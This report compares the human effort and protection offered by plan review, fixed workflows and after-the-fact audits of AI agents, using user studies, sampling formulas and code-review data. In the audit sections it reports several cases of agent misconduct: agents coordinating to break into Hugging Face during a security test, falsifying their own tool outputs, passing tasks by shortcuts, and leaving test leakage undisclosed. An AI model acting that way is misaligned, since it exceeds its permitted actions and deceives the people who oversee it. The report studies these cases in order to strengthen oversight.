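| Task | Original plan | After editing | No involvement | Edited plan only | Supervised execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
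| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The people who edited the plan and then let the assistant run it, which is the simplest form of plan review, got the fewest correct results. The difference in averages was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that plan review does harm overall. But it gives no sign of a general benefit either, and editing significantly lowered the average quality of the plans.

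Editing helped with the currency task. The plan put the user's two transactions in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. Splitting the step solved this, but most people didn't do it. In the alarm task, the plan was right from the start, and editing made both the plan and the results worse. Participants used the button for deleting a step 394 times, more than the add and split buttons combined. Some of them found the plans too detailed, and someone tidying up a plan could easily remove a detail the assistant needed.

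He et al. also asked people whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit, 80% to 89% trusted the currency plan, which never produced the right result. Being able to edit made little difference. In all four groups, only about half of the judgments about plans matched the plans' quality.

The researchers think people accepted flawed plans because the plans looked good, with a clear structure that covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The flaw in the currency plan may also have been unusually hard to notice, because the plan broke a rule about the format. The onboarding tutorial explained this rule, but a person reading the plan for its meaning could reasonably have found nothing wrong.

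The trust measure is also a little harsh. The credit card plan scored 3, so the researchers counted anyone who trusted it as mistaken. Yet when the assistant ran that plan without human involvement, it got the right result 78% of the time.

Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and lowered people's confidence in the plans. Participants who did both editing and supervision received pay for ten extra minutes because their sessions took longer. As a rough estimate, the two together added less than two minutes per task.

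A defender of plan review could object that the participants were doing tasks set by someone else. They compared each plan with written instructions and received an extra five pence for each good plan and each correct result. People with their own goals know things that the instructions leave out, so the study is better evidence about whether people notice faults in a plan than about whether they can correct a misread goal. A newer model would also make fewer bad plans, although people would then make a larger share of their edits to plans that were already right.

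### From the plan to the work

Approving a plan is useful only if the plan governs what the agent does next. In He and colleagues' study, 235 of the 717 cases that had a plan with the top score still ended in a wrong result. In almost half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail of it wrong. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action.

In the trip to Japan, for example, the plan was correct, but when choosing among the available itineraries, the assistant usually picked one that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have prevented this, because the plan contained no mistake. People who supervised the execution did somewhat better, though most still missed the error. A good plan still mattered, because plans that scored 1 or 2 led to a correct result only 1.8% of the time.

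Mozannar and colleagues saw a similar gap in Magentic-UI. Its agents can take several actions within one step and change their approach without going back to the lead agent, and they often did more than the step described. In the aquarium task, the system assumed that one participant did not live in Washington state, which affected the price. Another participant noticed that the system was looking up prices somewhere other than the aquarium's official site. Both mistakes are compatible with a plan to "find the ticket prices", a step that a reviewer would have had no reason to object to.

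More recent models do follow explicit instructions in a plan closely, at least at the beginning. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents tasks in which two pieces of information, A and B, were useful and could be read in either order. The plan specified which to read first. On 96 customer service tasks for a shop, GPT-5.6 Luna read A first in 91% of runs when instructed to start with A and in 0.3% of runs when instructed to start with B.

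The agent read A first in 85% of runs without any plan. A reviewer who approved the first version and then saw the agent read A might credit the plan with something that would probably have happened anyway. The title refers to the opposite error, which is to remove the plan, see almost no change, and conclude that the agent pays little attention to plans, when a different plan would have changed its behavior completely.

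The agents' default choice depended heavily on the order of the records. Li and colleagues reversed the records in a customer's account and ran the tasks again with three models. Without a plan, the share of runs that began with A fell by 63 to 98 percentage points. With a plan, the agents nearly always read the record it named, in either order. Reviewers therefore have reason to write down any choice that matters, because the order of a list may otherwise decide it. The plan may not need to be long, since a single sentence stating the priority was enough to steer most of these choices.

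Following the plan did not clearly improve the final results. Li and colleagues also ran 40 tasks to completion, 1,080 runs in total. Depending on the model and the type of task, the success rate ranged from 19.4 points lower with a plan to 8.3 points higher. For the shop and airline tasks, the results were too uncertain to show whether the plans helped, harmed or made no difference.

These experiments are only an indirect test of plan review. Models wrote the plans, and no person approved them. Both versions of these plans were also acceptable, whereas a reviewer would hope to correct real mistakes. The plan stayed in the agent's context (the text it can draw on) throughout each run, so the experiments can't show what happens in long tasks where the plan drops out of context.

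Some problems only arise when several agents work at the same time. Carbowitz and Kumar used their method to rebrand a client's website, with twelve tasks in four rounds. The orchestrator had to intervene three times because one agent's code changes had broken tests belonging to another agent's task. They now recommend that plans treat a test file as dependent on the parts of the software it tests. Reviewers can check future plans for this dependency, but the reviewer of the original plan had little chance of noticing it.

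A longer plan could settle more of these details in advance, but it would take longer to read. Participants in both user studies already complained about wordy or overly detailed plans, and Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing may become too costly as the number of steps grows. They suggest showing plans at several levels of detail, or separating the steps that need feedback from those a person can safely ignore. Someone would then have to decide which steps are safe to ignore, and in the aquarium task, those would probably have included looking up the ticket prices.

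## The case for auditing work after it is done

The agent's plan gave no sign of trouble, but a person who opens the aquarium's website can see at once whether the agent reported the right ticket price. An auditor judges what the agent actually did rather than a forecast, as a plan reviewer does. This matters when a good plan still leads to a wrong result, as it often did in He and colleagues' study.

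People also tend to care more about the result than about how it was reached. The team with the stack of papers wants to know which trials had a placebo, and a correct answer is equally useful whether the system got it from the trial's arms or by searching every paragraph. So the same audit works for a fixed workflow, an approved plan or a swarm whose structure nobody wrote, and the team can keep using it if a new model divides the task differently.

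The best argument for auditing, though, is that it saves reviewers time. A team can estimate how often a system is wrong by checking a random sample, and the sample size it needs hardly depends on the size of the stack. A sample of 300 papers gives about as precise an estimate for a stack of 500,000 as for one of 5,000. Random selection also brings in cases that nobody thought of, such as the sham surgery that the placebo workflow's designers forgot. If 1% of the papers report it, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

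Auditors can check a result to see whether the answer is right, or a trace to see whether the method was sound. Investigators start from a known failure and try to establish how it happened. The ten minutes in the running example cover only an audit of a result.

### How many results to check

Let *q* be the true share of wrong answers. One answer picked at random is correct with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. A team that finds no errors in its sample can ask how large *q* could be before such a clean sample became implausible. The usual convention sets the limit at a 5% chance:

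(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*.

| Audits without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Hours, at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 5 |
| 300 | about 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 5,000 |

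Fifty hours is not much more than the forty that the example allows for designing a workflow. Five thousand hours is two to three years of full-time work, and it only lowers the bound to 1 in 10,000. These bounds also assume that the audits find no errors. A single error among 300 audits raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the team picks papers at random, rather than taking the first 300 or the ones the system flagged as uncertain, and that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor catches only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 2%, and some results are too hard for anyone to judge. These two assumptions are enough for papers the system has already finished. To apply the bound to next month's papers, the team must also assume that neither the system nor the kind of paper will change much. If the team switches to a new version of the model,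 it has to start the count again.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use the same formula in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* to calculate how many audits will probably find at least one failure. If 25% of the work has a problem, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including a case. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if 5% of the work has a problem, and the formula gives 459 for 1%. They suggest that when failure rates are low, auditors should look for signs of risk instead of choosing work at random.

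Auditing work that looks suspicious is a reasonable reply to the objection that sampling misses rare errors, but it has drawbacks. A sample chosen this way can't give the overall error rate, so a team that wants to catch rare errors and also measure that rate has to divide its hours. The team also has to know what looks suspicious. Extra audits of surgical trials would catch the sham surgery problem sooner, but a team would order them only if it had already thought of sham surgery.

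Whether rare errors matter depends on the harm each one does. One wrong placebo record in 10,000 would hardly affect a summary of the evidence, but one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account might be serious. Finding no errors in an audit of 300 payments would be almost no evidence against an error rate that low. Auditing a sample also leaves most errors uncorrected. If 1% of 100,000 answers are wrong, auditing 300 will find about three of the 1,000 errors.

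### Right answers by the wrong method

An AI agent can reach the right answer by the wrong method. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study from the research institute Data & Society, describes a case from a computational biology lab that tests AI agents on ordinary lab work. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The lab's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly's speeds to represent the whole group. Those speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

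A defender of result audits can reasonably reply that a random sample of results would probably have exposed the shortcut, because on other sets of flies the chosen fly would often have been faster or slower than the rest. A shortcut that gives the right answer in 300 random cases is fairly dependable for cases of that kind. This reply doesn't work for a task that a lab performs once, and it weakens as new data start to differ from the old. It also won't satisfy a scientist who has to report the method along with the result.

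In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) checked 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests for weak methods. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a map of approaches known to work. They then scored every run on how well it matched the map and whether it moved sensibly from exploring the code to editing and testing it. They classed 10.7% of the passing runs as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent had, for example, retried blindly or skipped verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

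The range between models is more informative than the 10.7%, which depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. They tuned that cutoff on one score in a pilot and then applied it to a somewhat different score. An unusual but sensible run could also score badly, because the map contains only approaches that other runs had taken. Every Lucky Pass did pass its tests, so the study provides little evidence about how often weak methods lead to wrong results.

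Auditing traces takes much longer than auditing results. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, before answering. Reading that log takes about half an hour, so 300 such audits would take 150 hours. Passi and Singh note that even after reading the log, the reader often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve this, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

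*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making long records easier to audit. A program groups the parts of a record that belong to the same activity, such as a request, the agent's action and its response, and links each part to its source. It then connects related activities in a graph. A language model reads the organized record and points out decisions that a person should verify, with the evidence for each.

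They tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The models saw only what came before the objection. Working from the raw record, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. With the organized record, the range was 37% to 61%, and all eight improved. Longer sessions were harder. For three of the models, the average on raw records fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Organizing the record raised the average for the longest third to 53%.

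In another experiment, the researchers planted five changes in each of 100 software projects. The changes contradicted the project's documentation but passed all of its existing tests, so an audit that only reran those tests would have missed every one. Organizing the evidence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code from 0.46 to 0.67 (out of 1), but its score for understanding what had changed stayed at 0.60. An auditor using the tool would have a better idea of where to look but would still have to work out what had changed.

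Sun and colleagues also tried the method on five research tasks based on problems from real projects. In one, an agent's check of a connection to an online service had passed because the agent reused a stored response, so the live connection remained untested. In another, data reserved for validation had leaked into training and produced an apparent gain. The coding agent Codex disclosed none of the five problems on its own but all five when the review tool prompted it. Five selected cases can't show how often this would happen, and none of the experiments measured how much time the tool saves a human auditor.

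### Reconstructing a failure

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on a security test coordinated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigation involved.

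They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a million tokens of English takes about fifty hours to read.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which also needed checking. This was difficult because the messages made little sense without their context and the agents' reports were often hard to follow. One agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets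 of transcripts. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" because the reasoning in the transcripts often swayed it.

Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the model this time, but thinks this will probably change.

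Random sampling helped even here, where the records were too long for three people to read. To check how complete the records were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the action that had sent it. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

The investigators could not fully trust the record, because agents had falsified some of their own tools' outputs in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Auditing a trace only makes sense if the agent can't rewrite it, so someone has to arrange secure storage before the work starts. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organizations also secure access to logs, rules on how long to keep them, and the right to an independent assessment,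 so that they don't depend on the vendor's goodwill after a failure.

Despite this labor, the investigation covered only part of what people might want to know. OpenAI set its dates and questions, and the questions left out how training had produced the behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. Most failures are far simpler. For example, a reviewer can find the faulty step behind one wrong placebo answer by looking at one trace.

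### When the audit comes too late

An audit can't undo harm. A customer can cancel a wrong order after an audit finds it, but nobody can take back data that an intruder has copied. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents carried out much of the Hugging Face break-in within 13 hours. Even a daily audit might have come too late to stop it.

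Defenders of auditing can reply that an audit has to follow the work but can still come before the consequences. A placebo answer does no harm until the team publishes its summary, and the team can hold back the whole stack until the sample passes the audit. An agent can prepare payments without sending them, or change a copy of a database instead of the original. This works for a lot of office tasks, though it delays the benefit and somebody has to build the holding stage. It doesn't work when the action is the task, as when an agent negotiates with a supplier by email. In those cases, people need to limit what the agent may do or be able to approve its actions beforehand.

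Late discovery is a milder version of the same problem, and a team can reduce it by spreading its audits out. Suppose a change in the papers makes the system get 5% of its answers wrong. By Bodkin and colleagues' figures, 45 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one error. A team that audits ten papers a day, which takes under two hours, would reach 45 within five days. A team that saves its audits for the end of the quarter would need the same number, but it could have three months of answers to redo, and other people may have already used some of them.

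Someone also has to act on what an audit finds. Metz and Stone report that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The Indian Express reports instead that nobody realized for two months what the agents were doing. Both accounts may be true if the team saw the internet access without understanding what it was part of. In that case, more frequent checks would have helped little unless they also led someone to ask why the models were going online. Passi and Singh advise organizations to decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or demand a rerun, and to give those people time for the job.

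### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit that can stop a release. They propose it for the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and a flaw that gets into a trained model may be impossible to detect and expensive to remove. Auditors would check whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it.

The auditors choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model learns, and study it without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. For up to about ninety minutes, team members explain without help from AI what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect, but nobody has to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. If the team fails, every release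 that depends on the work stops until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The proposal rules out penalties for individuals because people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

Bodkin and colleagues analyzed code changes in 2,135 public GitHub repositories from 224 organizations to show that human attention is thinning. They compared early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026.

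- For changes without detected AI use, the share that got a review from someone other than the author held at about 80%.
- For changes with detected AI use, the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor.
- For accounts that submit hundreds of changes per quarter with automation tools, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Among repositories active throughout the period, it fell only to about 40%.
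- Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 level for changes with detected AI use and to 46% for the others.

The typical regular contributor also submitted nearly three times as much code at the end of the period as at the start. Comments per line may therefore have fallen because reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over far more code. That fits the worry about attention, but comments are an indirect measure of understanding, and Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures only as a reason to look closer. Company code may also differ from public code.

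Bodkin and colleagues argue for a small number of audits partly because of their deterrent effect. They cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. If that carries over, 17 audits a quarter could make people more careful with the work that isn't audited. Most of the oversight effort would then come from every team staying ready to explain its work, rather than from the audits themselves. Bodkin and colleagues do not estimate how many hours this would take, and no company has yet piloted the scheme.

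## How the costs grow with the number of tasks

Auditing a random sample takes about the same time however many papers there are. Plan review takes longer with each additional paper, because people have to read a new plan for each one. A fixed workflow falls somewhere in between, because people design it once but still have to deal with the papers it can't handle.

### Three formulas

In the notation of the running example, a stack of *N* papers takes the following oversight effort:

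- fixed workflow: *D* + *N* × *e* × *x*
- plan review: *N* × *p*
- post-hoc audit: *n* × *a*

With the example's values, the workflow takes 40 + 0.005 × *N* hours, plan review takes 0.05 × *N* hours, and every six audits take one hour.

| Papers | Fixed workflow | Plan review | Audit of every result | Audit of 300 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.5 hours | 5 hours | 16.7 hours | – |
| 1,000 | 45 hours | 50 hours | 167 hours | 50 hours |
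| 10,000 | 90 hours | 500 hours | 1,667 hours | 50 hours |
| 100,000 | 540 hours | 5,000 hours | 16,667 hours | 50 hours |

Plan review takes an eighth as long as the workflow for 100 papers, but nine times as long for 100,000. Auditing every result from the 100,000 papers would take one person eight to ten years.

The workflow and plan review cost the same when *D* + *N* × *e* × *x* = *N* × *p*. Solving for *N* gives the break-even volume:

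*N* = *D* / (*p* − *e* × *x*) = 40 / (0.05 − 0.005) ≈ 890

Changing one of the invented values at a time shows how much the result depends on them.

| Change to the example | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| None | 890 |
| Design takes 120 hours | 2,670 |
| Reading a plan takes 10 minutes | 250 |
| Resolving an exception takes an hour | 1,330 |
| 10% of papers are exceptions | 1,600 |
| 20% of papers are exceptions | none |

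In the last row, exceptions take an average of three minutes per paper, as long as reading a plan. The workflow then never saves enough time to make up for the time spent designing it, however large the stack.

Because a workflow needs maintenance, whether it is worth building depends on how many papers it processes per year rather than in total. If it needs ten hours of upkeep a month, the team has to process about 2,670 papers a year just to justify the upkeep. A workflow for an occasional question may therefore never be worth building, even if it processes several thousand papers over a decade.

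### Exceptions and task types

At 100,000 papers, exceptions account for 500 of the workflow's 540 hours. The workflow's total time therefore still grows linearly with the number of papers, but by 18 seconds per paper, compared with three minutes for plan review.

Reducing the share of exceptions saves more time as the number of papers grows. Suppose another 40 hours of design would halve the share, from 2% to 1%. Above 16,000 papers, the extra design saves more time than it takes, and at 100,000 it saves 250 hours of work on exceptions. Designers can also lower the share by letting the workflow answer doubtful cases that it used to pass to a person. This reduces the hours just as much, but some errors then go unnoticed.

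The figures so far assume that one workflow handles all 100,000 tasks. If the tasks instead belong to 200 types of 500 tasks each, the team needs 200 workflows. Designing them takes 8,000 hours and the exceptions take another 500, for a total of 8,500. Plan review still takes 5,000 hours, because a reviewer spends three minutes on each plan whatever its type. If there are more than 112 types of equal size, plan review takes less time than fixed workflows.

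Real tasks rarely divide so evenly. Suppose ten of the types have 9,000 tasks each and the other 190 share the remaining 10,000. The team could design workflows for the ten large types in 850 hours, including exceptions, and review plans for the rest in 500 hours. The total of 1,350 hours is far less than either arrangement would take alone. However, the team would have to know in advance which types will be large, and sorting tasks into types also takes some time.

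Workflows can also share parts. A step that lists the arms of a trial is useful for many questions besides the one about placebos. If every workflow after the first took 20 hours instead of 40, the 200 equal types would need 4,520 hours in total, again slightly fewer than plan review.

Audit effort also depends on the number of task types. A random sample of 300 from the whole stack gives the overall error rate, but it contains only one or two tasks of each type, so auditors could easily miss a type that fails completely. To show that no more than about 1% of answers are wrong in each type, they would have to check around 225 of the 500 tasks of each type and find no errors. For 200 types, this takes 7,500 hours.

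### Equal hours, unequal protection

For 1,000 papers, the workflow takes 45 hours, and plan review and the sample audit take 50 hours each. With the workflow, people have studied the known cases and resolved 20 exceptions, but nobody has looked at the other 980 papers. In plan review, someone has read all 1,000 plans but none of the answers. In the sample audit, the auditors have checked 300 answers and, if all were right, can put an upper bound of roughly 1% on the error rate, but they have not looked at the other 700 papers.

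Suppose ten of the 1,000 answers are wrong. If all ten come from a plan based on a misreading of the question, a good plan reviewer could prevent all of them. If they come from the model misreading a paragraph, plan review prevents none, while the audit finds about three. A workflow's designer might have removed the cause before the first paper was processed, or might have introduced it by forgetting to account for sham surgery.

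Auditing a fixed number of answers also corrects a smaller share of the errors as the total number of answers grows. If 1% of 100,000 answers are wrong, the audit misses 997 of the 1,000 errors. If each of those takes somebody an hour to correct later, the corrections take twenty times as many hours as the audit did. None of the studies described so far measured the errors left by all three arrangements on the same tasks, so the table can't include the time needed to correct them.

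### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice about when to spend effort. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a legal command whose content lawmakers settle before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court settles afterward. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging what they did.

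Kaplow argues that the choice depends largely on how often the command will apply. If thousands of drivers use a road every day, working out a safe speed once saves them and the courts from working it out again. If a situation comes up once in ten years, lawmakers may do better to leave the details to a judge. The same reasoning applies to the break-even volume, with the workflow in place of the rule.

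The article also separates the timing of a command from its level of detail. A rule can be crude or elaborate, and so can the test that a court applies afterward. The running example mixes timing with detail, because it compares forty hours of careful workflow design with three minutes of plan review. These options differ in thoroughness as well as timing, and a team could also write a crude workflow or study each plan for an hour.

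The comparison with courts fails for sampling. A court that judges twice as many cases does about twice the work, which is why frequent use favors rules. Auditors who only want to know the error rate can keep the same sample size as the number of tasks grows, so the highest volumes favor reviewing work after it is done. Courts also see only a small share of what people do, but the prospect of a penalty influences much of the rest. An audit of 300 finished answers does not change the other 99,700 unless someone uses the findings to repair the system and run it again.

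In law, part of the work a standard creates falls on the people subject to it, who have to work out, or pay a lawyer to work out, what it requires. An agent does the equivalent in computing time, which doesn't count as oversight effort, so judging afterward seems to take less effort here than it does in law. Plan review differs from both rules and standards. It is probably closest to an advance ruling, in which a taxpayer asks the authorities about a transaction before making it. The official does the work before the transaction, but each new transaction needs a new ruling.

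### A company where the code tripled

The formulas assume that the hundred-thousandth plan gets the same three minutes as the first. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a company where the volume of work outgrew the people checking it. (This is a different team from the one that tested plan editing.)

The company sells customer support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it makes the change part of the product. A colleague usually reviews the change before it is merged, so the review is an audit of finished work before it has consequences.

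The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers had started using AI tools in different months. The researchers compared each adopter's monthly output before and after starting, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This staggered difference-in-differences design relies on the assumption that, without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

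Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI in their main estimate, with a jump of about 12% at adoption and further growth as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant. This uncertainty matters little for reviewers, who had to handle the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

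The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and the company's code review process changed considerably.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
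| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Automated review overtook human review shortly after the company announced its goal. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures do not show how much attention each change received.

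In absolute numbers, people at the company were doing more reviewing than before, but the amount of code that no person reviewed grew much more. If the starting shares hold for early 2025, pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did, and those that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Waiting times followed the same pattern. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Times for all pull requests recovered sooner because more of them did not wait for human comments. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

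Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers allowed for how busy the developers were. The lost human reviews may rarely have caught anything serious, or the automated reviewers may have caught those problems instead. Problems may also remain in the code, since a team undoes only the changes whose faults it has noticed. He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects, outages and problems that make code harder to maintain.

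These results come from one unusual company, which put no limit on spending for AI tools, had many new code repositories and wanted the technology to succeed. The researchers regard its productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. They describe the trends in review without modeling their causes, because they have only one series from one company. A bank that requires human approval for every change might have built up a longer queue or merged less code. The company's target may also have contributed to the trends, since it counted merged pull requests regardless of how they were reviewed.

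There are signs of similar pressure on human review elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues found fewer human comments per line in public repositories. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews other studies of the same problem. In one, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, autonomous coding agents increased developers' commits (saved changes to code) by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the gap to bottlenecks in review, testing and other later stages. That is plausible, but the extra commits may also have been less valuable.

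Bhati proposes tracking a "Verification Tax", the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. This ratio is a poor measure of oversight effort because it rises whenever generation gets cheaper, even if the reviewers' hours stay the same. Teams can also lower it by approving work without reading it, as Bhati warns.

### The share that people can check

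The cost formulas start from the number of tasks and give the hours. Most teams have the opposite problem, with a fixed number of reviewers and more work arriving every month. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models this case with a formula for the share of outputs that get a check:

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*k* × *G*)

Here *G* is the number of outputs and *V* is the human capacity for checking. Machines can check a share *m* of the outputs at any volume, and each remaining output takes *k* units of human capacity. The formula applies until people have enough capacity to check all the remaining outputs, at which point the share checked is 100%.

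In Gan's example, machines can check 20% of the outputs, and people have enough capacity for half of the rest. The share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If the number of outputs doubles, the same people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. If machines could check everything, it would stay at 100%. Starting from 100 outputs and doubling twice gives these numbers:

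| Outputs | Checked by machines | Checked by people | Unchecked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60% |
| 200 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 40% |
| 400 | 80 | 40 | 280 | 30% |

The people are as productive in the last row as in the first, but the amount of unchecked work has grown sevenfold. As volume keeps rising, the share of work that gets checked falls toward the 20% that machines can handle.

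By the same approach, a fixed budget of 500 hours for the 100,000 papers in the running example would let reviewers read 10% of the plans, or auditors check 3% of the results. A team with a workflow could use those hours to design it and resolve 92% of the exceptions. If the number of papers doubled to 200,000, all three shares would halve, to 5%, 1.5% and 46%. A team with a workflow can therefore handle more papers before it runs short of people, but it still runs short eventually.

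Gan's formula also roughly fits the software company, if only human reviews with written comments count as checks. These covered 39% of pull requests at first. With 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times the volume, the formula predicts 39% × 1.5 / 3.1, or about 19%, and the actual figure was 21%. A single before-and-after comparison is a weak test, and other definitions of a check give very different results. Counting any human review gives 68%, and counting automated review gives 84%. The model assumes that a mechanical check really checks the output, but a manager would want to know whether this is true of an AI reviewer. The model also doesn't cover how many of the unchecked outputs are wrong.

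Gan suggests that human capacity could eventually shrink, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it, and junior employees will get less practice if AI does the work. This effect would appear only once today's beginners reached senior positions, so nobody can test it yet.

Reviewing capacity can also grow with demand. Gan examined records from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026 and reviews rose from 4,764 to 75,859. Each paper has received about four reviews since 2021, up from three. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, which is still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' stated confidence also fell slightly, from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale.

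This is partly because, since 2025, every submission must have an author who is registered to review, so each new paper comes with someone who can help check the others. A company can also ask engineers who submit code to review other people's changes, but an agent that produces ten times as many changes adds no reviewers.

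## How the costs grow with the difficulty of the task

The volume formulas allow three minutes for each plan and ten for each audit, whether the task is to spot a placebo or to rebuild a payment system. Harder tasks take longer to review, and how much longer depends on whether the difficulty comes from the task's length, its novelty, or how hard its result is to check.

Length, novelty and difficulty of checking don't always go together. Copying the inventory of a large computer cluster into a database takes about 2,000 calls, but it involves almost no new decisions, and anyone can compare the copy with the original. Deciding whether sham surgery counts as a placebo takes a few minutes, but the first team to face the question has no precedent to follow. Predicting whether a treatment will still benefit patients in twenty years may also be quick, but nobody can check the answer until then.

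### What each difficulty does to the hours

Suppose a task has ten times as many steps as the placebo question but is no harder in other ways. If the workflow takes ten times as long to design, each plan takes ten times as long to read, and exceptions take ten times as much work, all the hours grow tenfold and the break-even volume stays at about 890. In practice, long tasks often repeat the same steps, and one instruction in a workflow or plan can cover a thousand machines. Length adds more work for people who audit traces, because the trace records every call. Auditing only the result may take no longer than before, since a long calculation can still end in one number.

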